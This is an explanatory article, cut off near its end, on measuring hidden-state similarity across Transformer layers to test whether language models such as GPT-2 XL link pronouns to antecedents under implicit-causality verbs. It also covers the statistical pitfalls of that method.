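# Layer-by-layer similarity of hidden states as a test for syntactic distinctions in Transformer language models

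## What is a hidden state, and why might a pronoun's resemble its antecedent's?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words that could fill a place in a text. Almost all current ones are Transformers, neural networks that represent each word as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revise it in a series of steps called layers. A hidden state is the vector for one word at one layer. Researchers compare the hidden states of words within a sentence to find out which grammatical relations those states reflect. In *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*, Davis and van Schijndel (2020) took fragments such as "The mother amused the girl because she" and measured, at each layer, how similar the hidden state of "she" was to those of "mother" and "girl". They took greater similarity to "mother" as a sign that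 the model had linked "she" to "mother" as its antecedent, the noun it refers back to.

A pronoun's vector might resemble its antecedent's because of how Transformers pass information from one word to another. Training does not require this resemblance, and it is expected only under certain conditions.

### From tokens to hidden states

Models work on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words are mostly single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. The largest version, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers, each of which produces a vector of 1,600 numbers for every token. If each of the seven words in the fragment above is a single token, one pass through the model produces 336 hidden states, in addition to the seven vectors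 it started from.

Those starting vectors, the embeddings, come from a lookup table. "She" gets the same entry in every sentence (many models also add a vector for the token's position), so at this point the pronoun cannot resemble one candidate noun more than another because of anything the sentence means. As *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) puts it, the initial embedding "carries no context information on its own". Context arrives afterwards, by addition. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives the formula in its current form, which in words is:

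hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + outputs of the attention heads in layer ℓ + output of the feed-forward block in layer ℓ

The feed-forward block processes each token separately. Only the attention heads bring in information from other tokens, so any information from "mother" in the vector for "she" must have come through them at some layer, even if a feed-forward block changed it later.

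Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, so the hidden state is a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information stays in the total unless a later layer removes it, and they saw hints that some components do remove it. A trace of the antecedent might enter at layer 15 and be gone, or obscured by other additions, by layer 48, which is a good reason to look at every layer separately.

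Transformers also normalise vectors, typically by subtracting the mean of the numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. GPT-2 normalises the copy that enters each block and does not rescale the running total itself. BERT, the other main model in the early similarity studies, follows the older design and normalises after each block, so its hidden states are rescaled totals.

### Attention as weighted copying

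Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. For the token "she", a head computes a query vector from that token's hidden state and a key vector from the hidden state of each token it can attend to. It scores each of these tokens by taking the dot product of the query and the token's key (multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results) and dividing by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A token whose key matches the query well gets a large weight.

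The head then adds a weighted sum to the hidden state of "she". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this sum with one term per token, which is the token's vector multiplied by its attention weight and by a matrix that belongs to the head. The weights determine which tokens the information comes from, and the matrix determines what form it takes when it is added. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate. This makes similarity hard to interpret, because a head can put all its weight on the antecedent and still add a vector very unlike the antecedent's.

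Some attention heads do put weight on a pronoun's antecedent. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) identified heads in recent models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families in which mentions of one entity attend to each other, for example "he" to "John". In these models, several heads share some of their parameters to save computation, but each head's output is still the same kind of weighted sum.

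### Left-to-right and two-sided models

In GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and to tokens on its left. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) dropped that restriction, so every token in BERT draws on the whole sentence. The two models are therefore trained differently. In BERT's training, 15% of the tokens are hidden, and the network predicts each one from the final hidden state at its own position. GPT-2 predicts every token from the ones before it, so it predicts "she" from the final hidden state of "because".

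GPT-2 computes the hidden state of "she" only once the pronoun is in the input, so that state cannot affect the choice of "she". The model uses the state's last layer to predict the next word. The same is true of verbs. In "the agent of the rockers who were", the preference for "were" over "was" comes from the hidden state of "who". A pronoun's similarity scores and the probability the model gave that pronoun therefore come from different positions in the sentence.

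The one-way flow also means that changing a word can affect only the vectors at that word and after it. If an experimenter replaces "amused" with "applauded" in "The mother amused the girl because she", the hidden states of "mother" in GPT-2 stay the same at all 48 layers, because the verb comes after the noun. Any change in the similarity between "mother" and "she" must therefore come from "she". "Girl" follows the verb, so its vector and that of "she" may both change. In BERT, the hidden states of "mother" can depend on both the verb and the pronoun, so a rise in similarity may come from the noun's vector moving towards the pronoun's.

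### Four relations between words

The comparison has served for relations of quite different standing, some of them fixed by grammar and some only a matter of likelihood.

Syntax can strictly limit which noun a pronoun refers to. *Picking BERT's Brain* (Lepori and McCoy, 2020) uses sentences like "The person believes that the politician loves himself", where "himself" must refer to the politician. If "him" replaces "himself", it cannot refer to the politician, which leaves the person as the only possible antecedent in the sentence.

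Subject-verb agreement is also strict, so "cats is" is ungrammatical. It is difficult for a model because the subject need not be the nearest noun. In another of Lepori and McCoy's sentences, "The doctors by the cars are ugly", the subject of "are" is "doctors", although "cars" is right next to the verb. They always gave both nouns the same number, so that a match in number could not reveal which one was the subject.

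Grammar restricts the antecedent of a relative clause less tightly. In "the agent of the rockers who", the clause that "who" opens may describe either the agent (the higher noun) or the rockers (the lower noun). The choice may stay open until the next word, where "was" would indicate the agent and "were" the rockers. English speakers tend to choose the lower noun, so *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) uses that reading, called low attachment, as its baseline condition. Speakers of some other languages tend to choose the higher noun. *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that reported preferences vary even within a single language, and that likely causes include the position of the phrase, plausibility and implied intonation.

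The last of the four depends on the verb. Most readers take "she" to be Sally in "Sally frightened Mary because she was so terrifying", but Mary in "Sally feared Mary because she was so terrifying". Linguists call "frighten" and "fear" implicit-causality verbs. Readers tend to look for the cause in the subject of "frighten" and in the object of "fear". The strength of this tendency varies by verb. Davis and van Schijndel took their figures from a study by Ferstl and colleagues, who had people complete fragments of such sentences and scored each verb from 100 (every continuation about the subject) to −100 (every continuation about the object). "Amused" scored 67 and "applauded" −84.

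A verb's bias can be overridden, so it is not a rule of syntax. Lyu and Wang (2022), in *Implicit Causality and Pronoun Resolution in Intersubjective Discourse Relations*, give the example "Lucy praised Mary because she was very satisfied", which is acceptable even though "she" is Lucy, against the bias of "praise". The connecting word also affects whom people expect the pronoun to mean. They expect Lucy after "Lucy disappointed Mary because she", but Mary after "Lucy disappointed Mary so she". In Lyu and Wang's reading experiments in Chinese, the verb's influence disappeared when "although" replaced "because". Researchers still disagree about where the bias comes from. Pozniak and Hemforth (2025), in *Interference of Implicit Causality in Relative Clause Processing*, describe one camp that places it in the verb's meaning, as an empty slot to be filled by an explanation, and another that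 places it in speakers' knowledge of the world.

The implicit-causality preference is soft, but it is useful for studying syntax because it also affects how people attach relative clauses. Davis and van Schijndel build on experiments by Rohde and colleagues that used fragments such as "John detests the children of the musician who". People usually continue such a fragment with something about the musician, the nearer noun. They write about the children more often after "detests" than after a neutral verb like "babysits", presumably because detesting calls for a reason and the relative clause can give one. An experimenter can therefore change one verb early in the sentence and check whether the change shifts both the reading of a later pronoun and the attachment of a later clause.

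Newer models do show the bias, though unevenly. In *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025), every model showed it with at least one way of asking the question. When the models had to choose between two options, however, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model reversed the effect in one task, while the 70-billion-parameter version got it right.

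### What copying does to similarity

Let p be the pronoun's vector before a layer and n the antecedent's. Suppose that one head gives the antecedent weight a, and that W is the head's matrix. Leaving everything else out, the layer turns p into p + aWn. The simplest measure of how far two vectors point the same way is their dot product, and the new dot product with n is

(p + aWn)·n = p·n + a(n·Wn)

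So the dot product of the pronoun's and antecedent's hidden states changes by a(n·Wn). If W roughly preserves the direction of n, then n·Wn is positive and the dot product rises in proportion to the attention weight. This is the only reason to expect similarity to track a relation. If W rotates n by 90 degrees, n·Wn is zero and the dot product does not change, even though the pronoun's hidden state now contains information from the antecedent.

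For example, suppose p = (1, 1), n = (0, 1) and a = ½. A head that copies n unchanged gives (1, 1.5), which raises the dot product with n from 1 to 1.5. A head that rotates n to (1, 0) gives (1.5, 1), and the dot product stays at 1. If the noun had been (0, −1), the rotating head would have given (0.5, 1). The noun can therefore be identified from the first number in the pronoun's vector, even though the rotating head leaves the dot product with the noun unchanged.

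The update also lengthens the pronoun's vector from about 1.41 to about 1.80 in both cases. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, so it rises from 0.71 to 0.83 for the copying head and falls from 0.71 to 0.55 for the rotating one. The score can therefore fall even when the pronoun's vector gains the information the researcher is looking for.

The best-known evidence gives some support to the idea that real heads preserve direction, but does not establish it. Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in a small one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, and in somewhat larger models they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. However, they tested whether attending to a token makes the model more likely to output that same token. This test covers the path from input vocabulary to output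 vocabulary, so a head can pass it while rotating the vector in between. They also relied on eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. They treated mostly positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying, but warned that this is not proof. For example, the matrix W with rows (1, −10) and (0, 2) has positive eigenvalues 1 and 2, but it sends n = (1, 1) to (−9, 2), so n·Wn is −7.

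A head's size also limits how much of the noun's vector it can pass on. Heads often work in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while a hidden state in GPT-2 XL has 1,600. If a 64-dimensional head in a model that wide kept only the part of n within a random 64-dimensional subspace, n·Wn would be about 4% of n's squared length. A single head's contribution should therefore be modest unless the head specialises in the features where the noun's vector is large.

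A sentence with two candidate nouns adds one more term. Suppose a head copies faithfully and puts weight a₁ on noun n₁ and weight a₂ on noun n₂, and let both nouns have length L. The pronoun's dot product with the first noun then gains on its dot product with the second by

(a₁ − a₂)(L² − n₁·n₂)

The researcher wants to know the first factor, which noun got more attention. The second factor shrinks as the nouns become more alike. "Mother" and "girl" are both singular, female and human, so a head that copies only gender and number would bring "she" closer to both by almost the same amount. We should therefore expect small differences from such sentences, even in a model that links the pronoun to the right noun.

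### Encoding and using

A model encodes a distinction if its hidden states contain information about it that some measurement can detect. It uses the distinction if changing that information changes its output. A model can encode a distinction without using it, just as a parcel's label can carry the sender's address even though changing that address would not affect where the parcel is delivered.

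The strength of the claim that a hidden state "encodes" something depends on the measurement. Lepori and McCoy require only that BERT's vectors match a model built from the word in question better than one built from a random noun. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) requires much more. A simple classifier applied to the hidden state must recover the right answer and give the opposite answer when the item is reversed, and control classifiers must do no better than chance. Swapping "amused" for "applauded" and checking whether the similarity shifts is close to the reversal test, but it lacks the controls.

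Papers also differ in what they mean by "use." *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) defines used information as the information that the model's decision carries about the correct answer. This is a correlation, so it does not identify which part of the hidden state the decision depended on. Finding that out requires causal intervention, which means altering the hidden state during a run and seeing whether the output changes.

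A hidden state can hold the correct answer without changing which answer the model gives. In an example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the correct answer Z is either 0 or 1, and the hidden state holds Z exactly. The model gives the answer "0" a score of 0 and the answer "1" a score of Z − 2, which is −2 or −1. It picks the answer with the higher score, so it always answers "0".

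Trained networks can also encode information in their hidden states that they make little use of. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small models that process nested brackets. Their hidden states encoded how deep the nesting was, how far apart brackets stood in the nested structure, and which open bracket was due to close next. Deleting the information about depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while cutting attention to the bracket due to close destroyed it. For subject-verb agreement, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that early in training, a classifier could tell from the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's own predictions reflected it.

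The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, classifiers recovered little about the count from some middle-layer states, yet swapping those states between images flipped the models' answers. The same may be true of a pronoun whose similarity to its antecedent never rises, if an attention head has copied the noun's vector in rotated form and later layers use that copy.

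## How is the comparison made, step by step?

### Writing the sentences

The comparison needs pairs of sentence fragments that differ in one word, such as "The mother amused the girl because she" and "The mother applauded the girl because she". Readers tend to take "she" to mean the mother in the first and the girl in the second. Since only the verb changes, any difference between the two hidden states of "she" must come from it.

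Both candidate nouns should match in gender as well as in number. In "The mother amused the boy because she", gender alone identifies the mother, so a model could link "she" to "mother" while ignoring the verb. Davis and van Schijndel therefore measured similarity only in same-gender sentences. They combined 246 verbs with 14 male and 14 female nouns, such as "king" and "queen", to make 6,888 sentences, 28 for each verb.

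Matched nouns still differ in meaning and frequency, so "she" may be closer to "girl" than to "mother" regardless of the sentence. One remedy is to swap the nouns. Lepori and McCoy allowed every noun in either position, so "The doctors by the cars are ugly" has a counterpart in "The cars by the doctors are ugly". If "doctors" tends to have a higher similarity whatever its role, that favors the subject in the first sentence and the other noun in the second.

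It also helps to choose verbs with the same number of tokens. If "applauded" splits into more tokens than "amused", every word after it shifts to a later position. In GPT-2, the starting vector of "she" depends on the word's position, so the vector would change for a reason unrelated to causality.

### Collecting the vectors

The researcher runs the model once on each sentence and saves the hidden states of "she", "mother" and "girl" at every layer. For GPT-2 XL that makes 144 vectors per sentence. The context-free starting embeddings are also worth saving, because if the tokens line up across sentences, any effect of the verb at that stage must come from a mistake in the code.

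A noun that the tokenizer splits has one hidden state per piece at each layer. Davis and van Schijndel used the last piece's hidden state, because only the last piece can draw on the whole word in a left-to-right model. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) support this choice in *From Tokens to Words*. They trained a classifier to tell real words from shuffled pieces of words using hidden states from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It reached 89% accuracy with the last piece but only 61% with the piece before it. They also inserted the last piece's hidden state into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. For about 23% of the split words, the model failed to do so correctly with the hidden state from any layer, so the last piece is the best choice, but its hidden state may not represent the whole word.

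Using the last token to represent a split word is especially unsafe in early layers, where the model may not have assembled the word yet. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, artificially split words that normally have one token and measured how closely the hidden state of the last piece came to match that of the intact word. In Llama 2, the match was close for "folder" (cosine 0.94) but poor for "food" (0.51). Across twelve models, those with learned position vectors, which GPT-2 uses, needed 5 to 10 layers to assemble a word, while those with the newer rotary scheme needed 1 to 5. A similarity score from layer 3 of GPT-2 may therefore compare "she" with a fragment of a noun.

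Results can depend heavily on which piece of a split word is used. In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) trained classifiers to identify the case of Finnish nouns from the hidden states of a multilingual version of BERT. Accuracy was 90.7% with the last piece and 33.0% with the first. This is an extreme example because Finnish marks case at the end of the word. The gap was smaller in English and in higher layers. The tokenizers they examined split only 14% to 17% of English words, so experimenters working in English can usually find enough nouns that stay whole.

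### Scoring two vectors

Let x and y be two hidden states with D coordinates each (1,600 in GPT-2 XL), and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of their own coordinates. The usual scores are:

cosine: cos(x, y) = Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² · √Σyᵢ²)

Pearson: r(x, y) = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / (√Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · √Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Spearman: ρ(x, y) = r(rank(x), rank(y))

Each sum runs over the D coordinates, and rank(x) replaces each number in x with its rank from smallest to largest. All three scores range from −1 to 1.

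Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two vectors after each vector's mean is subtracted from its coordinates. If x′ᵢ = xᵢ − x̄ and y′ᵢ = yᵢ − ȳ, the Pearson formula becomes Σx′ᵢy′ᵢ / (√Σx′ᵢ² · √Σy′ᵢ²), which is cos(x′, y′). The two scores are therefore equal whenever both vectors have a mean of zero. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, found that the means are close to zero for older word vectors that ignore context, so the choice of score made no practical difference there. The hidden states of a Transformer need not have means near zero. One reason to prefer Pearson for GPT-2 is that the model's normalisation also subtracts each vector's mean before a block processes it. Pearson correlation between two hidden states is thus the cosine between their normalised copies, before the learned scaling and shift are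 applied.

The three measures can give very different scores for the same pair of vectors. For x = (1, 2, 3) and y = (2, 1, 3), cosine is 0.93, while Pearson and Spearman are both 0.5. Changing the last coordinate of each vector from 3 to 9 raises cosine to 0.99 and Pearson to 0.97. Spearman stays at 0.5 because the order of the coordinates has not changed.

Lepori and McCoy chose Spearman correlation because it is less sensitive to extreme values. They tested whether the coordinates of BERT's vectors follow a normal distribution, and over 99% of the vectors failed. With 768 coordinates, the test detects even slight departures from normality, so they repeated it on random subsets of 300 coordinates, and nearly half still failed. Davis and van Schijndel used Pearson correlation.

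Ranks discard the size of every difference. When many coordinates are close to zero, a tiny change can move one of them past dozens of others in the ranking. Zhelezniak and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements of word similarity and found that none was best in every case. On one standard test, Spearman raised agreement from 40.8 to 46.0 (out of 100) for GloVe vectors, which have large outliers, but made almost no difference for word2vec vectors, which have few. Researchers should therefore choose a score before seeing the results, or report all three.

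### The similarity contrast

Suppose that the scores at one layer come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | she–mother | she–girl | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "amused" | 0.66 | 0.70 | −0.04 |
| After "applauded" | 0.65 | 0.71 | −0.06 |

The similarity contrast is the first difference minus the second:

(0.66 − 0.70) − (0.65 − 0.71) = 0.02

It is positive, as expected if "amused" brings the pronoun closer to the mother. Yet "she" is closer to "girl" in both sentences, so anyone who looked only at which noun scored higher would conclude that the verb made no difference.

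Raw scores are poor evidence because many things besides reference raise or lower them. *TextNCA* (2026) describes an experimental language model that refines its hidden states in repeated steps. Between the first and last steps, the similarity of "Paris" and "France" rose from 0.48 to 0.57, but the median similarity of arbitrary word pairs in the same prompt rose from 0.22 to 0.43. The lead of "Paris" and "France" over that median therefore shrank from 0.26 to 0.14. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) report that randomly chosen words also score as highly similar in GPT-2 and BERT, and that a few coordinates can dominate the score.

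The contrast removes much of this. Suppose each score is a sum of four parts:

score = b + v + n + e

Here b is the general level of similarity at that layer, v is the verb's equal effect on both scores, n is the advantage a noun has after either verb, and e is the part that depends on the particular combination of verb and noun. Subtracting one noun's score from the other's within each sentence removes b and v. Subtracting one sentence's difference from the other's then removes n. So if "girl" scores higher because it is closer to the pronoun, or because it resembles "she" in meaning, that advantage cancels out. This leaves only the e terms, which a sensitivity to implicit causality would affect.

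The cancellation is exact only if the similarity is the sum of its parts, which may not be true of cosine. Suppose that the nouns' vectors have equal length and that "amused" adds something to the pronoun's vector that is equally similar to both. The gap between the two dot products stays the same, but the pronoun's vector may grow longer, and cosine divides by its length. If it grows by half, a gap of −0.06 shrinks to −0.04. The contrast is then 0.02, as in the table, although the verb has not brought the pronoun closer to one noun than the other. This artefact can be detected with noun pairs for which the pronoun starts out closer to the subject. Their contrast is negative if the gap has only shrunk, but positive if the verb has made the pronoun more similar to the subject relative to the other noun.

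It also helps to report the two halves of the contrast separately. In the table, similarity to "mother" is 0.01 higher after "amused" and similarity to "girl" is 0.01 lower. If the same total came from one noun alone, it would be weaker evidence that the model switches between antecedents.

### From scores to a statistical test

Whether a contrast of 0.02 is reliable depends on how much contrasts vary from one verb or noun to another. The number of scores is a poor guide to the amount of evidence, because the scores aren't independent. Scoring two nouns in 6,888 sentences at 48 layers gives 661,248 scores, but they come from only 246 verbs and 28 nouns. Treating dependent observations as independent makes results look more certain than they are, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) lists this mistake among the common failures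 of research on language models.

Verbs matter most here because the bias belongs to the verb. If "amused" pushes pronouns towards the subject for some reason unrelated to causality, it will do so in all 28 of its sentences, so those sentences are only one piece of evidence about subject-biased verbs, repeated with different nouns.

The standard tool is a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates the effects under study from variation among the sampled words. Its fixed effects are the verb's bias, the noun's role (subject or object) and their interaction. The interaction is the similarity contrast averaged over sentences. Its random effects allow individual verbs and nouns to deviate from the average. *To transform or not to transform*, a paper on analysing reaction times, explains that random effects reduce false positives and let researchers judge whether a result would generalise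 beyond the words they sampled.

Some verbs may favour one noun over the other by accident. To allow for this, the analysis needs a random slope for each verb, which lets the gap between subject and object vary by verb. A random intercept for each verb gives little protection, because it only allows for verbs that raise or lower both scores together, and the contrast has already removed such shifts. Nouns need similar treatment, because a verb's effect may be larger for "king" and "prince" than for "father" and "boy".

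Researchers disagree about how many slopes to include. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how people understand accented speech, describes one school that includes as many as possible and another that keeps only those that significantly improve the fit. Extra slopes tend to reduce false positives but may make the analysis miss real effects. Sometimes a model with many slopes fails to converge. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) started with the fullest structure and removed slopes until the fitting procedure converged, which left only intercepts.

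The statistical model for the similarity contrast should keep at least the slope for verbs. If the full model does not converge, a simpler analysis is to average the subject-object gap over each verb's 28 sentences and compare these averages between subject-biased and object-biased verbs. This uses 246 numbers per layer instead of 13,776 and treats the verb as the unit of evidence. It does not show that the result would hold for other nouns, and neither analysis shows that it would hold for another trained network.

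### Which layers, and how many tests?

Lepori and McCoy examined only BERT's last layer because they considered it the one that most reflects context. This requires fewer tests but can miss a distinction that appears in an earlier layer and then fades. Testing every layer avoids that problem but introduces two others.

The analyst must choose how to enter layer into the statistical model. If layer is a number from 1 to 48, an ordinary regression fits a straight line, so a contrast that rises until layer 24 and then falls symmetrically would appear to have no trend. Entering layer as 48 unordered categories avoids this but gives 48 separate estimates. In either case, a significant interaction between layer and the contrast shows only that the contrast differs between layers. Finding the layers at which the contrast is above zero requires follow-up tests.

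The other problem is that some tests will come out significant by chance. If the verb never matters, 48 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 will produce 2.4 false positives on average. Davis and van Schijndel used a threshold of 0.005, which lowers that average to 0.24. The Holm correction adjusts the threshold to the number of tests. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/48, the next smallest with 0.05/47, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%.

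The outcome depends on which tests count as one family. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026), which compares how people and language models reuse each other's phrasing, applied Holm separately to sixteen tests of shared vocabulary and sixteen of shared meaning, so each family has its own 5% risk. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) is stricter and corrects for all 18 comparisons that were run, including a variant missing from the results table. A researcher who tries three similarity scores at 48 layers has run 144 tests and should correct for all of them, even if only one score appears in the paper.

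Neighbouring layers are also far from independent, because each adds a little to the same running total. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 95% between the hidden states of successive layers in some stretches, such as layers 23 to 28 of one model. Significant contrasts at 30 layers in a row may therefore amount to a single finding. Holm remains valid when tests are correlated like this, but it can be too strict. A permutation test takes the correlation into account. The researcher shuffles the bias labels among the verbs, recomputes the contrast at every layer, records the largest value across layers, and repeats this many times. A real contrast should exceed nearly all of these maxima.

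### Why not canonical correlation?

All three scores compare two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so they can miss a noun that an attention head has copied in rotated form. Canonical correlation analysis seems to solve this problem. It finds a weighted sum of the coordinates in each set of vectors so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the whole dataset (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018, *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*). Rotating either set doesn't change the result, because the weights adjust.

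Because of this flexibility, the method needs a lot of data. If one table holds the pronoun's vectors from 112 sentences and another holds the noun's, each column of weights has 1,600 entries to adjust and only 112 sentences to fit. It can generally produce any list of 112 numbers, so the lists from the two tables can match perfectly even if the vectors are random noise. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved more generally that any measure unaffected by all invertible linear changes to the vectors, which include rotation and stretching, gives the same result for every set of vectors with at least as many independent coordinates as examples.

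Davis and van Schijndel rejected canonical correlation because their relative-clause experiments had only 112 and 192 sentences. Even their 6,888 pronoun sentences would have been too few, because two unrelated sets of Gaussian noise of that size, each with 1,600 coordinates, would have a strongest canonical correlation of about 0.84. Those sentences also contain only 28 different subject vectors at each layer, since the subject's vector in GPT-2 cannot depend on the words after it. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that canonical correlation is sensitive to small disturbances when the data are nearly redundant in this way. A usable test would need thousands more sentences with far more varied nouns, and it would still produce one score for a whole set of sentences, whereas the similarity contrast gives one for each pair.

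## What did the comparison show for pronouns and relative clauses?

Davis and van Schijndel tested whether a verb's implicit causality affects language models as it affects people, who use it both to interpret a later pronoun and to attach a later relative clause. In the two Transformers they examined, the verb changed the hidden states in both cases but changed the predictions only for pronouns. The changes in the hidden states were small, and the statistical analysis does not show whether they would occur with other verbs.

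The study covered 25 LSTMs, which the researchers trained themselves, and one copy each of two existing Transformers, TransformerXL and GPT-2 XL. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary, with no attention heads to look back at earlier words. TransformerXL has 18 layers and learned from the same 103 million words of Wikipedia text as the LSTMs. GPT-2 XL learned from about a billion words, by the researchers' count. Because GPT-2 XL differs from the other models in both design and data, the researchers warned against drawing conclusions about which of the two mattered.

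### Pronouns: the predictions

To measure predictions, the researchers used the verbs and nouns from the same-gender sentences to build 6,888 sentences with one male and one female noun, such as "The king amused the queen because". The pronoun's gender identifies its antecedent, so the probabilities of "he" and "she" show which noun the model expects the sentence to mention next. The researchers measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. A word with one bit less surprisal is twice as probable.

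GPT-2 XL matched the human pattern. The regression in Davis and van Schijndel's supplementary tables gives these average surprisals for "she", in bits:

| | "she" is the subject | "she" is the object |
|---|---|---|
| After subject-biased verbs | 1.40 | 2.13 |
| After object-biased verbs | 1.86 | 1.62 |

The contrast for "she" is (1.40 − 2.13) − (1.86 − 1.62), or −0.97 bits, and for "he" it is −1.02 bits. These effects are large. When "she" refers to the subject, for example, the fall from 1.86 to 1.40 bits corresponds to a rise in probability from about 28% to 38%.

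TransformerXL showed only part of the pattern. Subject-biased verbs lowered the surprisal of pronouns referring to the subject, by 0.28 bits for "she" and 0.05 for "he", but the verb made almost no difference to pronouns referring to the object. The LSTMs showed only a difference of 0.02 bits for "he" referring to the subject, which the researchers dismissed as spurious.

All three kinds of model also favoured one gender regardless of the verb. The LSTMs and TransformerXL gave "he" more probability, and GPT-2 XL gave "she" more. Davis and van Schijndel balanced the sentences by gender, so this general preference could not produce the verb effect. The preferred pronoun still varies between newer models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) examined pronouns for occupations without context and found that the most likely pronoun for "accountant" was "they" in a 70-billion-parameter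 Llama model, "she" in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and "he" in both Gemma models.

Later studies have largely confirmed the finding about predictions. *Implicit causality in GPT-2* (Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg, 2023) again found that the model's surprisal values correlate with the verbs' bias. Davis and van Schijndel's follow-up, *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning* (2021), found the effect in all the English and Chinese models it examined, but little or none in the Spanish and Italian ones. ChatGPT also showed the effect in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), where it continued fragments like "Gary feared Anna because" with a pronoun for the object 95% of the time. However, a Qwen model in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* did not show the effect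 in its continuations under any of four prompts.

### Pronouns: the hidden states

To measure similarity, the researchers used the same-gender sentences. They expected the verb to have a weaker effect in these sentences, because only the verb's bias favours one noun over the other.

The LSTMs showed no effect of the verb. In TransformerXL, the pronoun was more similar to the object after object-biased verbs in layers 12 to 18, while its similarity to the subject did not change. The model's predictions showed the reverse, with the verb affecting only pronouns that referred to the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the pronoun was more similar to the subject after subject-biased verbs in layers 15 to 47, but similarity to the object showed no effect.

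It is unclear whether the effect in GPT-2 XL reaches the last layer. The paper numbers TransformerXL's 18 layers so that the last is layer 18. If it numbers GPT-2 XL's 48 layers the same way, the effect disappears in the last layer.

Davis and van Schijndel's tables make it possible to estimate how large the effect was. One of their regressions predicts similarity from the verb's bias score, the noun, the layer and the nouns' gender. For the subject, each point of bias changes the predicted similarity at layer 47 by

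−0.0000074 + 47 × 0.0000024 ≈ 0.000106

"Amused" (67) and "applauded" (−84) are 151 points apart, so the predicted difference between them is 151 × 0.000106, or about 0.016. Repeating the calculation for the object gives the following similarities at layer 47:

| | she–mother | she–girl | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "amused" | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.032 |
| After "applauded" | 0.642 | 0.621 | 0.021 |

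The similarity contrast is therefore about 0.01, on a baseline of about 0.64. "She" is closer to "mother" than to "girl" after both verbs. The pronoun also becomes slightly more similar to "girl" after "amused", which is the wrong direction for a human-like pattern. About a third of the rise in similarity to the subject is thus shared by both nouns, so looking only at the subject would overestimate how well the hidden state separates the two candidates.

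These are averages for two fairly strongly biased verbs. When the regression divides verbs only into subject-biased and object-biased, the verb raises similarity at layer 47 by about 0.009 for the subject and 0.004 for the object. This contrast of roughly 0.006 is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the scores around the regression's fitted values, which is 0.066. The 0.97-bit contrast in the language model's predictions is about two standard deviations.

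Davis and van Schijndel concluded that the models could make full use of implicit causality only when the nouns differed in gender. This may be true, but the comparison does not establish it, because the strong effect comes from surprisal in mixed-gender sentences and the weak one from similarity in same-gender sentences. Measuring similarity in the mixed-gender sentences as well would have separated the effect of gender from the effect of changing the measure.

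There is also reason to doubt that a larger similarity contrast means a model has learned the distinction better. The contrast at TransformerXL's top layer was about 0.023, or 0.28 standard deviations, roughly three times as large as GPT-2 XL's in the same terms, yet GPT-2 XL's predictions followed the verb far more closely.

### What "significant" means in this analysis

The regression for GPT-2 XL's pronouns used all 661,248 similarity scores, enough to make even tiny differences statistically significant. How to interpret such a result depends on what the analysis treats as random variation.

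Davis and van Schijndel's model has a random intercept for each of 14 items, one per noun pair. It has no random effect for verbs, although each of the 246 verbs contributes 2,688 scores. The following assessment is a reading of the tables that the researchers do not make.

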